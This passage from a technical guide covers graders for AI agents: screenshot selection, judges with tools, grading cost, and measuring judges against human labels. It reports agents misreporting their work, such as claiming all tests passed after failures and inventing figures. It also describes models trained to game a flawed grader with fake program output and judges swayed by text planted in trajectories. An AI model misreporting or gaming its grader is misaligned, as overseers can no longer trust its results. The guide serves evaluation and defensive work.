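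Suppose the loan agent had worked on a desktop and left a trajectory of forty screenshots, and the grader keeps two screenshots for each criterion. The table shows invented relevance scores from 0 to 10 for six of the forty, with the selected ones in bold.

| Screenshot | Cash balance | Broken loan condition | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: draft accounts | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9: audited accounts | **10** | 2 | 0 |
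| 17: bank statement with the third-quarter low | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 23: minimum-cash clause in the loan agreement | 0 | **8** | 1 |
| 31: the same clause, opened again | 0 | **8** | 1 |
| 40: finished memo | **9** | 7 | **10** |

A pruning rule leaves only one screenshot for the recommendation. Once a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the verifier can ignore earlier ones that score below 5. For the loan condition, three screenshots tie at 8. The verifier breaks ties in favor of later screenshots, since they probably show the most current state, so it keeps two copies of the same clause and drops the bank statement that proves the breach. Either keeping five screenshots per criterion or excluding near-duplicates would preserve the bank statement here.

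A grader that read only the last ten screenshots, 31 to 40, would see the clause and the memo but neither the audited accounts nor the bank statement. A grader that read all forty at once would see everything, but would have to find the few useful images itself, which gets harder as runs get longer. WebVoyager, an older grader, sends all the screenshots to the model, or the last 30 by default if there are too many. WebJudge, also older, selects screenshots for the task as a whole. It also leaves out the agent's final answer, so a false answer can't mislead it, but it can't catch one either.

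Rosset and colleagues credit the Universal Verifier's better agreement with people to how it handles screenshots, because it still agreed with them more often when all three graders used the same model. But the other two graders also differ from it in having no rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from choosing screenshots for each criterion.

The selected screenshots also let the verifier check what the agent claimed. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The verifier treats this as a contradiction. It also penalizes fabrication, such as a price that doesn't appear on any screen, and omission, such as naming the top hockey team in a conference after checking only one division. It accepts reasonable inferences from absence, such as reporting that there is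 no online booking when none of the pages offers it.

The provisional scores from step 1 help with these checks. A judge that sees the screenshots may use them to support a claim that the agent made without basis. The verifier therefore compares the scores given with and without screenshots, and large differences point to claims that need a closer look.

A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 model calls. Of these, 47 were for relevance scores, which a smaller model could produce.

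### When the evidence never reaches the judge

Selecting evidence well doesn't help if the evidence never reaches the grader. Scale gave a judge a financial memo known to be correct, and the memo scored only 0.5. The software that prepared the judge's input had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts, which were images. When Scale added a vision model to process the charts, the same memo scored 0.98.

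The first judge had still marked the chart criteria as met, while writing that it could not verify the data. The charts in this memo were correct, but the judge could not check them and could have given the same credit to a wrong chart. After the fix, the grader caught an error in another memo, where the model had drawn one bar with the wrong sign, showing a gain instead of a loss. That memo's score fell to 0.35.

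Shi and colleagues conclude that judges tend to give unearned credit for what they can't see, but they don't test why. A likely reason is that a judge asked for a yes or no can't answer "I can't tell". If the rest of the memo is correct and nothing contradicts the missing chart, "yes" seems the more plausible answer. Adding a third verdict, "evidence unavailable", and withholding the score until somebody fixes the input is better than failing everything unverifiable, which would replace false passes with false fails. A developer can also test for missing inputs by asking the judge to report a value that appears only in a chart.

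Conversion to text removes formulas as well as charts. A spreadsheet's text shows a total but not whether a formula produced it or the agent typed it in. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,464 criteria for investment-banking work into nine kinds of check. Six of the nine involve properties such as formulas, layout data or links between files, which can disappear when software turns a file into text or an image.

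### Searching a long text record

Many agents leave a text record instead of screenshots, and it can be too long for a model to read at once. Rao and Li's *Beyond 1M+ Tokens* describes an agent that moves customer records to a new database and reports that all tests pass, although three tests failed when it ran them 230 turns earlier. The agent also reports that it merged duplicates by email address, but an earlier command merged them by last name. Neither the report nor the earlier record looks wrong alone, because the report reads like an ordinary summary and the agent might have fixed the failed tests later.

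Rao and Li compared three ways of finding planted failures of this kind in 100 synthetic trajectories, which ranged from 100,000 to 2 million tokens (words or parts of words). The first gave a judge the whole record, or quotations from each section if the record didn't fit. The second began by discarding irrelevant sections with a filter that needed little compute. The third used an agent that searched the record with database queries and used each result to decide where to look next.

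At 2 million tokens, the searching agent averaged an F1 of 0.80 at $0.49 per evaluation, compared with 0.60 at $1.48 for the judge that read every section. The cheap filter did no better, because it scored each section separately. In 42% of the failures, it kept only one half of the evidence. Searching had no clear advantage on short records. At about 100,000 tokens, two of the models did as well or better when they read everything.

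Rao and Li's company, Judgment Labs, sells this kind of grader and built the test from its own grader's traffic. The planted failures were also unusually common, appearing in 55% of the sections. The explanation for the filter's weakness is still convincing, and it applies to the Universal Verifier too. Step 2 scores one screenshot at a time, so a screenshot that matters only together with another may get a low score and never reach the judge.

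### Graders that inspect the final environment

Some evidence isn't in the trajectory. For example, an agent may update a spreadsheet with a command while the open window still shows the old numbers. A judge that saw only the last screenshot would fail the agent, but opening the file would show that the work was correct.

*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a grader that makes such checks on desktop tasks. It receives the task, the first and last screenshots, and access to the computer as the agent left it. The grader first lists the conditions that must hold if the task is complete. For each one, it chooses a tool, reads the result and decides whether it needs more evidence. It can run commands, open files with application-specific tools, or click through the interface. A condition passes only if the grader finds explicit evidence for it, and the score is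 the share of conditions that pass.

In one task, the user wanted the VLC media player to hide its playback controls permanently. The last screenshot showed no controls, but it couldn't show whether they would stay hidden after a restart. The grader looked for the settings file in the wrong folder, searched again and eventually found the saved setting. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, such checks raised accuracy from 78.5% to 86.9%. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that, across web search, data systems and desktop work, judges with tools did better on average than judges that only read the record.

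A grader needs more than access to the computer. When Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, could explore the interface without first listing conditions, it rejected many more successful runs than it did from screenshots alone. Apparently, when it couldn't find evidence of the work, it concluded that the agent hadn't done it. Listing the conditions first and using more direct tools reversed this effect.

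Most of the remaining errors came from wrong conditions for passing a run. One user asked the agent to mirror an image. The grader found the flip in the editing program's history and passed the run, although the agent had never saved the image. In other cases the reference verdict is debatable. A user asked for the terminal theme "Solarized Dark", and the grader failed a run that had set a different dark theme. The benchmark's script accepts any dark theme, so this counts as the grader's mistake, but the user might well agree with the grader.

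The threshold can also hide an important failure. A score above 0.8 counts as success, so a task with six conditions can pass with one unmet, even if the agent never saved the file. Requiring every essential condition to be met would prevent this.

The final environment also doesn't show how the agent reached that state, so it can't reveal that a memo was copied. *Claw-Eval* (2026) therefore combines three sources: a record of the agent's actions, logs of the requests that outside services received, and a snapshot of the final environment. If a task involves sending an email, the record would show the attempt, the log would show whether the mail service received it, and the snapshot would show what the agent left behind.

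### What agent graders cost

On the desktop tasks, a single judgment from screenshots used about 3,000 tokens with GPT-5.5. The interactive grader used a median of 14,900 tokens, but its average was 59,500 because a few difficult cases needed long investigations. With Qwen3.6, the average was about 139,000.

An agent can still be cheaper than a simple judge if the rubric is long. Dücker and colleagues at the data company Handshake compared their own agent grader, Gandalf, with three others. The table gives the model cost of grading 24 tasks once with Gemini 3 Flash.

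| Grader | What it examines | Banking | Personal assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Original files and tools, many criteria per session | $9.81 | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files, one criterion per call | $46.73 | $1.53 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a fixed series of steps | $53.25 | $12.12 |
| AutoRubric | The whole trajectory, one criterion per call | $80.92 | $1.43 |

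The banking rubrics average about 103 criteria per task, while the personal-assistance rubrics average only 16 or 17. AutoRubric sends the whole trajectory again for every criterion, so its cost grows with the number of criteria. Grading a single banking task this way with GPT-5.4 cost $189. Gandalf's judge instead opens the files once and uses what it finds to grade about half the rubric.

The agents' work on the 24 banking tasks cost $14.36. Grading it cost about 0.7 times as much with Gandalf and 5.6 times as much with AutoRubric. In training, where every task needs many rollouts, a developer would pay this added cost for each rollout. The ratios would be lower for more expensive agents.

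The best choice also depends on where the evidence is. Archipelago made almost as few errors as Gandalf on the banking tasks, where most of the evidence is in documents. It made about four times as many as Gandalf on the personal assistance tasks, where a criterion may depend on whether the agent sent a message or booked an appointment. AutoRubric came much closer to Gandalf on those tasks, probably because the trajectory records such actions as tool calls. A judge that reads the trajectory may therefore be good enough for a short rubric about recorded actions.

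Giving Gandalf's judge the banking agents' market-data tools made no measurable difference, and neither did written guidance on banking conventions. The agents had often already saved the relevant data in their folders, and many criteria stated the expected value. Splitting the rubric into smaller batches, with 4 criteria per session instead of 16, raised the cost from about $26 to $72 without improving accuracy.

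### Keeping the agent and the grader apart

A grader with tools can damage the evidence it is inspecting. In the VLC example, the grader tried to close the program to see whether the setting would persist after a restart, and failed only because its clicks missed the button. The Interactive Reward Agent paper had to rerun the benchmark's scripts after each grading session because the grader might have changed the correct answer.

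Gandalf avoids this by waiting until the agent has finished and then working on a temporary copy of the files. It runs under a separate user account, and its tools can't change the agent's work or the environment's data. Claw-Eval adds reference answers and grading scripts only after the agent has stopped, which would have prevented the copying in Scale's financial-report task.

The grader also needs protection from text addressed to the judge, which a trajectory may contain because the agent wrote it or opened a web page or file that included it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that text written by an agent can sway even strong judges, and that better prompts reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The judge can't ignore everything the agent wrote, because it has to compare the agent's claims with the evidence. In *Gandalf the Grader*, for instance, the judge receives the agent's final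 message as context, according to the documentation.

The developer should therefore tell the judge to treat all text in the trajectory as material to assess, never as instructions, and to report any text meant to influence the verdict. This matters more when the judge has tools, because misleading text could then affect its actions as well as its verdict. Limiting the judge's permissions reduces the harm such text could do. The developer can also use code for any gate that code can check reliably.

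## Measuring the grader against human experts

A grader can give the wrong verdict even when it has all the evidence. To measure how often this happens, a developer has experts label a set of trajectories and compares their verdicts with the grader's. The comparison requires care because some common measures make a useless grader look good and experts often disagree with each other.

### Making a labelled set

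Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in unusual detail in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Each of the 2,458 cases in their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains one criterion, one piece of agent work, and a human label recording whether the work satisfies the criterion.

Peng and colleagues took the criteria from existing benchmarks and removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as "use the most up-to-date information" when no date was given. For benchmarks that came without agent trajectories, they generated the trajectories once and never changed them, so that the people and the judges assessed the same ones.

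The written guideline required annotators to accept paraphrases but treat exact numbers and formats strictly. An agent's plan to do something didn't count as doing it. A criterion passed only on positive evidence, so the absence of a visible violation wasn't enough. If annotators couldn't decide from the evidence, they had to flag the case instead of guessing. For the loan memo, a guideline like this would settle in advance whether "cash fell below the level the bank requires" counts as naming the minimum-cash condition.

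Several professional teams then labelled a pilot set, and Peng and colleagues hired the most accurate team for each kind of work. Both scored above 90%. Peng and colleagues reviewed the pilot errors with them and clarified the guideline. The hired teams and an internal group then each labelled the entire benchmark without seeing the other's labels or any judge's verdicts. The two sets of labels matched in 90.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.808. Peng and colleagues adjudicated the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours, which they value at $24,500, or roughly $10 per case.

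A developer who uses human labels to improve the judge's prompt has to hold some back for testing. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), two annotators labelled 60 items, half for developing the prompt and half for a final test. They labelled the test half only after the prompt was final. A judge qualified if its kappa was at least 0.70 on both halves and people rejected no more than 15% of its verdicts that an agent had lied. With 30 items in each half, one changed label shifts agreement by more than three percentage points, so a judge near the threshold could pass or fail by chance.

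The choice of trajectories also affects what the comparison can measure. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators reviewed only trajectories in which a judge had flagged an error, because checking the others would have taken much longer. Their labels show how many of the flagged errors were real, but not how many errors the judges missed.

### Error rates, balanced accuracy and kappa

The false-pass rate is the share of truly failing cases that the grader passes. The false-fail rate is the share of truly passing cases that it fails. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, however many cases each contains:

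$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{false-pass rate} + \text{false-fail rate}}{2}$$

Shi and colleagues compared their Interactive Reward Agent, the grader that inspects files and settings on a desktop, with human labels on 100 runs:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| People fail | 0 | 71 | 71 |

The grader agreed with people on 94 of the 100 runs. It passed none of the 71 runs that people failed (a false-pass rate of 0%) and failed 6 of the 29 that people passed (a false-fail rate of 21%), so its balanced accuracy was about 90%.

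Some of that agreement would occur by chance. People passed 29% of the runs and the grader passed 23%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass 0.29 × 0.23 of the runs and both would fail 0.71 × 0.77, which adds up to 61.3%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining, non-chance agreement that the grader achieves:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.940 - 0.613}{1 - 0.613} = 0.84$$

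Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

Raw agreement is misleading when most runs fail. A program that marked every run as a failure would agree with people on 71 of these 100 runs. If only five runs had succeeded, it would agree on 95. In both cases, its kappa would be 0 and its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The 100 runs included 15 tasks in the Chrome browser, and both people and the grader marked all 15 as failures. Agreement on them is 100%, but kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 100%. Those runs can't show whether the grader would recognize a success in Chrome.

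*AgentLTL* (2026) compares a language model judge with an automatic measure of whether an agent's answers were supported by its tool record. Over 1,917 runs, the two agreed 77.6% of the time. But 20.9% of answers passed the measure and 6.4% passed the judge, so chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, and kappa was only 0.09. The paper attributes the low kappa to the shortage of passing answers. The percentages also imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both, so the two mostly disagreed about which answers should pass.

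Precision, the share of the grader's passes that are correct, can be similarly misleading. On Shi and colleagues' benchmark, an older grader called WebRL had 100% precision but passed only one of 171 successful runs.

Kappa's weakness is that it changes with the success rate, even when the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of successes. Its kappa is 0.80 if half the runs succeed but 0.43 if 5% succeed, while its balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases. When events are very rare, kappa can be negative despite high agreement. If people find violations in two runs out of 100 and the judge flags two different runs, they agree on 96% of runs, but kappa is −0.02. One judge in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, had a kappa of 0.85 on one measure and about zero on two others. The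 paper attributes the low values to the rarity of violations. That may be right, but the judge in the 100-run example also missed both real violations, and two cases are too few to show whether it usually would.

Publishing the four counts is therefore best, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them. The counts also show how much evidence there is. Zero false passes in 71 failed runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and six false fails in 29 successful runs is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 38%.

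### How well judges do on RuVerBench

RuVerBench has 1,615 cases from research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 from coding trajectories, which average 49,400. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges, giving each model one criterion per call. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criterion, for some of the models and both groups of annotators.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
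|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |

Peng and colleagues average the two groups to get human reference scores of 94.5 for reports and 90.5 for trajectories. The best judges come within about a point of both, but the two human groups differed widely on trajectories. The hired annotators, whom Peng and colleagues had chosen for their accuracy and technical knowledge, beat the best judge by more than five points, while the internal group did worse than two of the judges.

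The comparison also favors the human graders. When both groups of graders gave the same label, it became the correct answer, so a group could lose points only where it disagreed with the other. A model judge could lose points on any case, including those where it was right and both groups were wrong. Judges that score near 95 may therefore be more accurate than their scores indicate, and better judges will be hard to rank with this benchmark. This matters because the models tested date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available.

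Judges differ far more on coding trajectories than on reports. Qwen3.5-27B scored only five points below the best judge on reports but 15 below on trajectories. Criteria about tool use and project rules were especially hard because a judge has to check them across the whole run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on criteria about planning and 72.1 on those about tools. A developer who chose a judge by its score on written reports could easily pick one that grades agents poorly.

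The agent satisfied the criterion in 83% of the coding cases. Only 145 cases are failures, so the false-pass rates for trajectories are based on a fairly small sample.

### Two kinds of mistake

Peng and colleagues read the errors of the strongest judges and found two main types. In partial satisfaction, the judge passes a criterion that has been only partly met. For example, one criterion required the agent to merge similar software tests into a single test with varying inputs. GPT-5.4 passed the criterion because the agent had done this for some tests, although other repetitive tests remained. In requirement expansion, the judge adds a condition that isn't in the criterion. For example, a report described a GitHub filter that blocks code matching public code, as the criterion required, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it because the report didn't call the filter a necessary precaution.

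Partial satisfaction leads to false passes, and requirement expansion leads to false fails. A judge can also replace a rule with a different one. One project rule required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because the user had written in English, applying a sensible general principle instead of the project's rule.

Strong judges make different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on trajectories. GPT-5.4 was strict on trajectories, often treating optional steps as required, but lenient on reports. Opus 4.7 was lenient on trajectories and strict on reports.

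This makes combining judges attractive, but their errors are not independent. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with error rates like these would overlap by only about 4% on reports and 7% on trajectories. The actual overlap is about three or four times that. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in training, cites a study in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes.

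### Strict prompts, several criteria per call and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also tested common ways to make a judge better or cheaper. They tried a flexible prompt, which allowed equivalent wording, and a strict prompt, under which a criterion passed only if it was explicitly and completely satisfied. They also tried majority voting, in which they ran the same judge several times and used the most common verdict. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy on coding trajectories, in points, with the strongest models first.

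| Judge | Flexible prompt | Strict prompt | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −2.5 | −9.2 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.1 | −1.0 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.1 | −4.6 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.8 | +2.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −5.6 | +8.5 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.2 | +11.8 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. Kimi K2.6 doesn't fit this well, since it is the strongest of the six judges and lost 9.2 points with the strict prompt. The strict column shows a clearer pattern, in which strictness helped the three weakest judges and hurt the three strongest. The weak judges may have been passing too much without it.

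The smaller changes in the table could be due to chance. These tests used a fixed fifth of the benchmark, about 170 coding cases, of which probably around 30 were failures. If the failures were spread evenly, the planning and tools categories had three or four each, and changing the verdict on any one failure would move the overall score by three or four points.

Voting helps only on criteria that the judge usually gets right. If a judge is right 80% of the time on a criterion, the majority of five votes is right 94% of the time, but if it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the criteria, which explains why extra votes eventually lowered its score. Most of the other judges gained mainly from the first three to five votes.

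Checking several criteria in one call had the largest effect. In most tests on reports, scores changed by a few points at most. On trajectories, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five. Peng and colleagues think the judge's attention is divided when it makes several decisions about a long record.

That may be only part of the explanation. A loss of 35 points would bring GLM-5.1 down to about the level of guessing, which would be surprising if distraction were the only cause. A judge that passed every criterion without checking would score 50. A judge whose replies the software couldn't read would also score 50, because RuVerBench assigns a random verdict to unreadable replies. Counting the unreadable replies would show how much of the loss comes from formatting.

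Either way, the result limits the earlier advice to give a judge all the criteria together. That advice was based largely on RAND's study, which measured errors in the total score, where wrong verdicts on single criteria can cancel out. Gandalf also graded many criteria per session without losing accuracy, but its judge could go back to the files for each criterion. For a judge that reads a long coding trajectory in a single pass, one criterion per call is safer until the developer has tested larger batches on labelled runs.

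### CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to measure verdicts on whole runs, rather than on single criteria as RuVerBench does. It has separate human labels for outcome and process. All the runs come from one small Microsoft agent, Fara-7B. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 of them, and annotators at Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two people per run.

The table compares the Universal Verifier, which grades each criterion using selected screenshots, with two older verifiers. Rosset and colleagues ran the older ones with their usual models and again with GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier. The figures are for outcome labels.

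| Verifier and model | Microsoft: kappa | False pass | False fail | Browserbase: kappa | False pass | False fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

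The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the fewest false passes on both sets. Its false-pass rate is 1%, but it also fails nearly a third of the runs that people consider successful.

The newer model mostly made the older verifiers stricter. WebVoyager's false passes on the Microsoft set fell from 45% to 10%, but its false fails rose from 24% to 44%. WebJudge's kappa on that set fell. This supports Rosset and colleagues' view that the design of their verifier matters more than the model. However, the older verifiers' prompts were written for other models, and some rewording might have helped.

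The Microsoft set probably overstates how well the Universal Verifier agrees with human experts, because the expert who designed the verifier used agreement on that set to choose between versions. The Browserbase set is a fairer test, but it is small. The published rates correspond to about 17 successful runs out of 106, so a 31% false-fail rate means roughly five runs. The difference in false passes is more reliable because it is based on about 89 failed runs. The Universal Verifier passed around seven of these, and WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 passed 25.

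Agreement is lower on process labels. The Universal Verifier's kappa was 0.59 on the Microsoft set and 0.43 on Browserbase's. Two people who scored the same process without seeing the verifier's output had a kappa of only 0.36 to 0.45, depending on how Rosset and colleagues measured it. Much of the shortfall therefore arises because people find it harder to agree on whether an agent worked well than on whether it finished the job.

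### Correction or anchoring

The Browserbase annotators labelled each run twice. They first judged it without the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and the reasoning behind it and could change their minds. After that, the verifier's kappa with their labels rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The counts below reproduce the published rates:

| | Before seeing the verifier | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 11 | 11 |
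| People pass, verifier fails | 18 | 6 |
| Verifier passes, people fail | 4 | 4 |
| Both fail | 73 | 85 |

The number of runs that people considered successful fell from 29 to 17. The verifier's verdicts stayed the same, so all the improvement in agreement came from this change.

The Universal Verifier's kappa of 0.58 in the comparison of verifiers is based on labels that annotators gave after seeing its output. This gives it an advantage over the other verifiers, whose reasoning the annotators never saw. It also weakens the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Before seeing its output, two annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57, while the verifier agreed with them at 0.39.

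The annotators may have been right to change their minds, because people easily miss real errors in a long trajectory. One annotator described a task that asked for a list of neighborhood maps. The agent found the maps but never gave the user the list, and the annotator had passed the run because the work looked nearly complete. In another run, the agent listed plausible services for a UPS location, but those services appeared on none of the screens.

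But people tend to follow suggestions they have seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators. Those who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. Models scored much higher against these labels than against labels from people working alone. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites experiments in which people went along with a model's judgment even when it was demonstrably wrong.

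The Browserbase results give some support to the view that annotators were correcting their own mistakes. If they had simply deferred to the verifier, they should also have changed their verdicts on runs that they had failed and it had passed. The number of such runs stayed at four, while the number that they had passed and it had failed fell by two thirds. Of 34 changes by individual annotators, 31 were from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. But four runs are very few, and a failing verdict gives annotators a specific fault to check, while a passing verdict does not. That specific fault could also make a mistaken failing verdict more persuasive.

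A better experiment would give some annotators deliberately false verdicts with plausible reasons. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends a similar check, planting wrong labels to test whether reviewers are paying attention. If annotators rejected the false verdicts and accepted the true ones, their later labels would be more trustworthy. Another option is to show annotators only the relevant screenshot, without the verdict. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) points out that fully independent labelling avoids anchoring but leaves the expert without any help, which is a drawback when there are hundreds of steps to read.

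Agreement between the annotators rose from 79.6% to 82.5% after they saw the verifier's reasoning, but their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. They labeled fewer trajectories as successes the second time, which raised the agreement expected by chance by more than actual agreement rose. The drop in kappa therefore doesn't show that the verifier's reasoning made the labels less consistent.

### When experts dispute the labels

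Expert labels can also be wrong or follow a different standard. AgentRewardBench is a set of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, and its annotators agreed 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 runs that those annotators had marked as successful, and the expert judged eight of them failures. In one of those eight, the agent was supposed to open the item with a picture of a desktop screenshot but opened one with a picture of a mobile screenshot.

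Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate of about 0.27, but it is the share of passes that the expert rejected. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the runs that the original annotators failed, which the sample leaves out. With 30 runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The expert also followed Microsoft's guidelines and reviewed only passes, and the second limit meant the check could not find runs that the annotators had failed by mistake. Still, a strict grader that correctly failed the eight runs the expert rejected would have been marked wrong on each one.

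Agreement between human experts depends heavily on how specific the question is. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) recorded which subgoal each step of a run was aimed at, whether the subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. A reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing their answers, and kappa between the two sets of labels ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. The outcome question in CUAVerifierBench, "Would a reasonable user consider this task done?", leaves more room for honest disagreement. Adding annotators can't remove that disagreement, but a guideline can settle the common cases, such as whether the agent may use a different booking site.

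### Which error matters more

In evaluation, the more harmful type of error depends on how often the agent succeeds. If a grader wrongly fails 10% of successful runs and wrongly passes 10% of failed ones, it reports a 14% success rate for an agent that succeeds in 5% of runs, and almost all of its errors are false passes. For an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs, it reports 82%, and most of its errors are false fails. The gap between the two agents shrinks from 85 points to 68, but their order stays the same. The order can change if the grader favors one agent's style, so a developer should check the error rates separately for each agent.

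The choice of grader can greatly change a published result. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B succeeded in 74.6% of runs according to the benchmark's own verifier, but in only 37.9% of the same runs according to the Universal Verifier. Given the error rates in the table above, the first figure is almost certainly far too high, and the second may be somewhat low.

In training, false passes are usually worse than false fails. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the learning signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. By this measure, false passes and false fails are equally harmful. But in one coding experiment they cite, the model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false fails, and 14.6 when most were false passes.

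The difference is much larger when the model can learn to cause the error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with decimals and planted errors in the grader. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format, and training was only slower. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the false-pass rate was very low at the start, but one model learned to write fake program output with made-up results. It ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader.

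False passes don't always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained coding models on tests that wrongly accepted some programs, and the models did not exploit those gaps more as training went on. A false-pass rate can't show whether false passes will increase, so a developer also has to read them and judge whether the agent could produce more of them on purpose.

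Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier with two scoring models, holding the rubrics fixed. Its kappa was 0.74 with GPT-5.1 and 0.68 with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 passed 12% of failed runs and failed 14% of successful ones, while GPT-5.2 passed no failed runs but failed 28% of successful ones. GPT-5.1 looks slightly better for comparing agents because its errors are more even. GPT-5.2 is the safer choice for training, provided that enough good runs still pass for the model to learn from.

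Even a false-pass rate of zero applies only to the agent that produced the labelled runs. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Training makes the agent stronger, so the developer needs newly labelled runs as the agent changes.

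## Improving a grader with labelled trajectories

Expert labels show how often a grader is wrong, and reading the cases where it disagrees with the experts shows why. Developers can use both to improve the grader in a loop. They grade a labelled set and sort the disagreements by cause. Then they change the rubric, the judge's prompt or the evidence step, and measure again on labels they didn't use to make the change.

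The sorting matters because each cause needs a different fix. For the loan memo, the disagreements might look like this:

| Cause | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The expert passed a memo without noticing that its cash balance came from the draft accounts | The label, after somebody rechecks the files |
| Unclear criterion | The judge fails "yes, if the largest customer pays on time", which the expert accepts | The criterion |
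| Ignored rule | The rubric accepts totals from the agent's script, but the judge fails one | The judge's instructions, or the judge |
| Missing evidence | The judge never received the bank statement that proves the breach | The evidence step |
| Unstable verdict | The judge passes the memo once and fails it the next time | The number of votes, or a code check instead |

Asking the judge to explain each verdict makes the sorting easier. *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of privacy and security advice, did this and reworded criteria that the judge interpreted differently from the researchers. The final judge's scores correlated with the researchers' scores at 0.96 on factual criteria, but only 0.78 on criteria about how a response delivered its advice. The researchers suspect that they had applied those criteria inconsistently too.

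Rewording a rubric can't give the grader evidence it lacks. In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), people checked automatic verifiers on 400 trajectories over four rounds of revision, and the verifiers' agreement with them rose from 81% to 89%. The disagreements came mainly from checks that covered only part of the task or used an incomplete or mismatched record of the application's state.

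If the developer corrects labels by rechecking only the cases where the expert and the grader disagree, every correction moves a label towards the grader's verdict, so agreement rises even if the grader is no better. Rechecking some of the agreements as well would reveal errors that the expert and the grader share. As a related precaution, *Veritas* (2026) uses benchmarks' official verdicts as labels only for tasks and candidate solutions that pass a set of checks.

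Improving a rubric without labels doesn't work well either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On one of three datasets, the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people, which can happen when clearer wording leads every judge to the same wrong reading.

### An AI agent repeats the expert's work

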